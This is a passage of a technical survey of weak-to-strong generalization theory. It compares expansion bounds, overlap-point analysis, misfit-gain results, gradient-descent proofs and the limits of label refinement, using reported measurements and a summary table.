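In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated the same quantities for a different task, outlining cell nuclei in images of a rat brain. The teacher was SAM, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, and simple rules removed some of its errors. The student was a network designed for overlapping nuclei. To apply the theorem, the researchers treated each nucleus as an input to classify and looked for its neighbours in a space of image features.

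Bai and colleagues found α = 0.19, a weak error of 0.17 and c_rel = 0.43. Unlike Lang and colleagues, they also included a non-robust share, which was 0.15. The simplified bound of Theorem 4.1 came to 0.32, and the student's true error was 0.16 or 0.17 (the paper gives both). They regard this as reasonable agreement, but 0.32 is well above the teacher's error rate and only slightly below the 0.36 that follows from the triangle inequality without any expansion. Theorem B.1 gives 0.25 for the same values, which still does not guarantee an improvement. The simplified theorem also may not apply, because it requires that the student disagree with the teacher or be non-robust on at most 26 per cent of inputs. The weak error and the non-robust share add up to 32 per cent, so the condition holds only if they overlap enough.

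No one seems to have published a comparable measurement for language models trained on the labels of weaker ones, where researchers have used the theory mainly to explain results. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses both of Lang and colleagues' bounds to explain why filtering pseudolabels can help, and warns that strict filtering may make the covered inputs too different from the uncovered ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes expansion to training inputs it calls overlap points.

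The oracle would be harder to build if the teacher were a language model. With the two-word rule, adding a single word is enough to turn a wrong pseudolabel into a correct one, but with a language model, one would have to generate paraphrases of a question until the teacher answered one correctly. If it repeated its mistake on all of them, one could not tell whether no correctly labelled neighbour existed or the search had been too short.

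## Weak-to-strong theories that modify or replace expansion

The expansion theorems assume that inputs the teacher labels correctly have neighbours among those it mislabels or leaves unlabelled, but they do not specify what kind of data would provide such neighbours. Shin, Cooper and Sala suggested an answer in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. Other theorists have since developed accounts that do not use neighbourhoods, either by relating the student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher or by analysing gradient descent on simplified data.

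### Overlap points

Shin and colleagues distinguish easy patterns, which both the teacher and the student can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. An overlap point is an input that contains both kinds. In the film reviews, the easy pattern might be the word "incredible" and the hard pattern praise in other words, such as "superb". A review that calls the film incredible and the acting superb is an overlap point, and one that only calls the acting superb is hard-only. The teacher labels the overlap review correctly because of its easy pattern. From enough such reviews, the student can learn that "superb" also indicates a positive review, and then classify hard-only reviews.

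The other inputs are little help in learning the hard pattern. Easy-only inputs have accurate pseudolabels but don't contain the pattern. Hard-only inputs contain it, but in the simplest version of the model the teacher gives each class a probability of one half on these inputs, so its labels are no better than chance.

The correction theorem of Shin and colleagues applies the argument of Lang and colleagues to these groups. Let O be the overlap points, H the hard-only inputs and α_H the teacher's error rate on S_i ∩ H. The theorem assumes that the student's robust correct answers on S_i^good ∩ O expand into S_i^bad ∩ H with factor c_rel. If the student disagrees with the teacher on a share e of S_i^good ∩ O and is not robust on a share ν of it, then

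err(f, y | S_i ∩ H) ≤ err(f, ỹ | S_i ∩ H) + α_H − 2c_rel · α_H(1 − e − ν).

For example, suppose the teacher is wrong on 40 per cent of the hard-only inputs, c_rel = 0.8 and e + ν = 0.05. A student with a weak error of 35 per cent on these inputs then has a true error of at most 14.2 per cent. A second theorem bounds the error on uncovered hard-only inputs. It is the one-sided bound of Lang and colleagues, with the student's weak error measured only on overlap points.

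Both theorems assume expansion from overlap points to hard-only inputs. This assumption would be plausible if inputs with similar hard parts counted as neighbours, much as in co-training. The share of overlap points in the data, which Shin and colleagues call the overlap density, doesn't appear in either bound because c_rel compares shares within the two groups. Density still matters because the student needs enough examples to learn from.

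The overlap account also applies to fewer kinds of mistake than expansion does. The two-word rule makes mistakes only on reviews that contain one of its words, and those reviews all have the easy pattern. It leaves every hard-only review uncovered, so the correction theorem has nothing to apply to. The overlap account cannot explain how a student corrects the label of "an incredible burden", where the easy pattern is misleading.

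### Finding overlap points in a dataset

Shin and colleagues estimate which inputs are overlap points in two steps:

1. Inputs on which the teacher has low confidence count as hard-only.
2. Each remaining input gets a score, which is its highest absolute cosine similarity to any hard-only input. Inputs with high scores count as overlap points and the rest as easy-only.

An algorithm sets both thresholds by detecting abrupt changes in the sorted values. The procedure needs no true labels beyond those used to train the teacher.

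In their main experiment, Shin and colleagues used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5) as the teacher and a linear classifier on the features of an 8-billion-parameter model (Llama 3) as the student. The estimated density of overlap points varied widely across 19 datasets; it was 77 per cent for Amazon product reviews and 13 per cent for PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with scrambled word order. For each dataset, they built training sets of a fixed size in which the share of overlap points ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The student's accuracy generally rose with that share. In the best cases it approached the accuracy of training on true labels, and in others it stayed near the teacher's or below it.

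The rise may also be due to more accurate labels, because replacing other inputs with overlap points removes those on which the teacher was least confident. Simulations with Gaussian data help to separate the two effects. Adding overlap points made the student better on hard-only inputs, but adding easy-only inputs, whose labels are accurate, did not. Detection errors in the simulations did the most damage when they let hard-only inputs into the training set. Letting in easy-only inputs mattered little until they made up about 30 per cent of the selection.

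The same estimate can guide data collection. In another experiment, an algorithm chose between a source with 90 per cent overlap points and one with 10 per cent. It favoured the source with the higher estimated density but gave a bonus to sources it had rarely sampled. This beat random sampling on the Amazon reviews, for example, but Shin and colleagues do not expect it to help where overlap points are rare or hard to detect.

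### Gains from disagreement with the teacher

Burns and colleagues had noticed that students who disagree more with their teachers often improve on them more. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend an earlier geometric explanation of this by Charikar and colleagues. It treats each model as a point, with the squared distance between two models equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. Training moves the student to the point in its class that is closest to the teacher. If the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and if it also contains the truth, then

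student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the squared distance between student and teacher. Suppose that the class is a straight line, the teacher is 2 units away from it, and the truth is on the line, 1 unit from the point closest to the teacher. By Pythagoras's theorem, the teacher's squared error is 5. The student's is 1, and the misfit is 4.

An engineer can measure the misfit without true labels, but disagreement alone does not show improvement. Here, assumptions about the student's class replace expansion in ensuring that the student moves towards the truth when it disagrees with the teacher.

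Neural classifiers do not usually form a convex class. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, avoid the assumption by averaging over many possible teachers, such as models trained on different samples. For squared loss, expanding the square gives

E‖f − y‖² = E‖ỹ − y‖² − E‖f − ỹ‖² + 2E⟨f − y, f − ỹ⟩.

The last term is zero if the student's prediction equals the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student. The gain then equals the misfit. A more general version covers other losses, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence that underlies cross-entropy.

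This result explains how a student can remove random variation between teachers, but not how it can correct errors that follow a rule. With a single fixed teacher, the average over possible teachers is that teacher, so the ideal student copies it exactly and gains nothing. For any other student, the general bound on the last term reduces the result to the triangle inequality, which cannot show an improvement.

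Xu and colleagues analyse an example where the teacher's weights vary randomly around a fixed mean, with variance B in each direction. A very large student learns from n of the teacher's labels by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. If the inputs have d dimensions and n is smaller than d, the student's gain over the teacher approaches B(1 − n/d) as n and d grow. When n is half of d, the student removes half of the variation. But because of how the example scales with d, the fixed part of the weights contributes almost nothing to the teacher's predictions. The predictions are therefore nearly pure noise, and a student that always answered zero would have a larger gain of B.

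In experiments with GPT-2 and Qwen models, students trained on the combined predictions of several teachers had a lower test loss than students of single teachers, as the theory suggests. However, variance contributed much less to the error than bias. The theory also led Xu and colleagues to use reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the teacher's and the student's probabilities, as the training loss for low-confidence pseudolabels. With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, this raised accuracy from 66.0 to 69.2 per cent on judging helpfulness, but only from 96.0 to 96.1 per cent on judging harmlessness.

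### How gradient descent reaches a better student

Neither expansion nor misfit explains why training produces a student with the required properties. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove that gradient descent can produce such a student on artificial images made of three patches. Two patches carry signals about the class and the third is random noise. An easy signal always looks the same within a class, while a hard signal appears with a plus or minus sign at random. The teacher is a linear network, for which the two signs cancel, so it is right only half the time on images with hard signals alone. The student is a two-layer network that can use separate filters for the two signs.

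Images with both kinds of signal play the part of overlap points, and the proof requires them to be much more common than hard-only ones. What happens next depends on the number of pseudolabelled images, n:

- With few images, the student eventually fits every pseudolabel, right or wrong, by memorising the noise in each image. It still learns the hard signals if n · p² is large enough, where p is the share of images with both kinds of signal. Otherwise its error stays in proportion to the share of hard-only images, like the teacher's.
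- With many images, the student learns both kinds of signal before it fits the wrong pseudolabels. If training stops at the right time, it predicts the true label of every training image, including those the teacher mislabelled.

The condition on n · p² refines the idea that the number of overlap points matters, because their share of the images matters too. If that share halves, the student needs four times as many images, and so twice as many overlap points.

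The result for few images also shows a limit of guarantees that start from the student's fit to the training labels. This student has zero weak error on its training set, but it disagrees with the teacher on about half of all new hard-only images because it gets nearly all of them right. Its training error therefore does not indicate how often it disagrees with the teacher on the population.

In a simulation with 30 per cent hard-only and 30 per cent both-signal images, the teacher's accuracy was 85.1 per cent. With 75 images the student's accuracy ended close to the teacher's, and with 2,000 it was higher. With 20,000 it became nearly perfect, then fell as training continued. Oh and colleagues observed this decline but have not proved it. They also tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits, with some digits dimmed to make them hard. On average, the student scored 1.4 points below the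 teacher with 500 images, 2.4 above with 1,000 and 0.7 above with 2,500, but results varied by several points between runs.

This student starts from random weights, whereas language models start from pretraining. Yao and colleagues, who tested pretraining checkpoints and found that students abruptly begin to beat their teachers, also propose a mathematical explanation. In their model, the truth depends on a single direction in d-dimensional space, and pretraining finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this direction is close enough to the true one and the teacher's bias is small enough, fine-tuning on weak labels keeps the student near the truth. A student that started from random weights would learn almost nothing, even from true labels.

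The proof guarantees success only if the student starts close enough to the true direction. The largest angle allowed is between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees, depending on the activation function, although simulations succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees. The theorem limits the student's distance from the truth but not the teacher's, so it implies an improvement only when the teacher is further from the truth than that limit. In the simulations, very long training moved good students back towards the teacher's level.

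Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume less about what pretraining has found. Their student learns a reward function that is a sum of several tasks, each depending on one direction in the input space. Pretraining has found an s-dimensional subspace that contains the target task's direction, but it has not identified the direction itself. The teacher is a small network specialised in that task. They prove that the student can then find the direction by stochastic gradient descent with roughly s^(3/2) examples, regardless of the input dimension d. For s = 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

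However, the guaranteed accuracy of the direction is never better than the teacher's, so the theorem does not show that the student surpasses its teacher on the target task. The benefit Awano and Suzuki prove is that the student largely keeps its pretrained features for other tasks, provided that those tasks have enough neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning on the target task, by contrast, destroys features that resemble the target.

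### Where training on weak labels fails

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) assume that a language model first infers a hidden concept, such as the type of task, and then answers accordingly. The pretrained student can answer correctly under each concept but assigns the wrong probabilities to the concepts. The teacher assigns the right probabilities but gives biased answers. Somerstep and colleagues prove that a student trained on a combination of pretraining data and weak labels inherits some of both biases, however much data it gets.

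An alternative is label refinement, in which the student sees examples of the teacher's answers and then writes new labels itself. The examples help it infer the concept, but imperfectly. If it infers the wrong concept 10 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of the new labels come from the wrong concept, however many questions it relabels. Somerstep and colleagues show that an idealised statistical procedure could recover the truth from the same information, but they consider it impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In their test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' answers.

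These results are consistent with the expansion theorems. Somerstep and colleagues require the student's error to approach zero, whereas the expansion theorems usually guarantee only that it is lower than the teacher's. A consistently biased teacher can also violate the expansion condition. If the teacher makes the same mistake on every variant of a question, the wrongly labelled variants have no correctly labelled neighbours and c_rel is zero.

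### What each theory needs

The table gives each theory's main assumption and then compares the theories on four points. "Missing labels" means inputs on which the teacher abstains.

| Theory | Main assumption | Explains how training finds the student | Covers missing labels | Measurable without true labels | Data model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Expansion and a robust student | No | Yes | No | Any distribution |
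| Shin and colleagues | Expansion from overlap points to hard-only inputs | No | Yes | Overlap density, approximately | Any distribution with easy and hard patterns |
| Mulgund and Pabbaraju | Convex class of students | No | No | Misfit | Any distribution |
| Xu and colleagues | Student close to the average of possible teachers | Only in the ridge regression example | No | Misfit, but not the remaining term | Any distribution; Gaussian in the example |
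| Oh and colleagues | Many inputs with both easy and hard signals | Yes | No | No | Separate signals plus Gaussian noise |
| Yao and colleagues | Pretraining ends near the truth | Yes | No | No | Gaussian with one dominant direction |
| Awano and Suzuki | Pretraining has found the right subspace | Yes | No | No | Gaussian inputs, additive reward |
| Somerstep and colleagues | Only the mix of concepts and the teacher's bias change | No | No | No | Mixture of known types of distribution |

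The theories that explain training apply only to very specific data, and their conditions involve quantities that nobody can measure in a language model, such as the angle to the true direction. Their strength is that they derive the student from a training procedure, while the expansion theorems assume a student that is already consistent. The two approaches could complement each other, because whether expansion holds depends on F, the class of students that training can produce, and analysing gradient descent could help determine which students belong to F.

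None of the papers proposing the newer theories tests the expansion bounds on real data. Bai and colleagues tested them on images of cell nuclei, but had to annotate 100 image tiles by hand to find the teacher's and student's errors. Misfit and overlap density take much less work to estimate, but neither gives an error bound without further assumptions that are as hard to check as expansion.

Expansion remains the most general of these conditions in two respects. It assumes no particular distribution, so the same theorems apply to film reviews, images of nuclei and the two views of a web page. It also handles both wrong and missing labels with the same neighbour links and the same notion of a robust student. The theories without expansion assume a teacher that labels every example, so they would not cover the 94 per cent of film reviews that the teacher leaves unlabelled.
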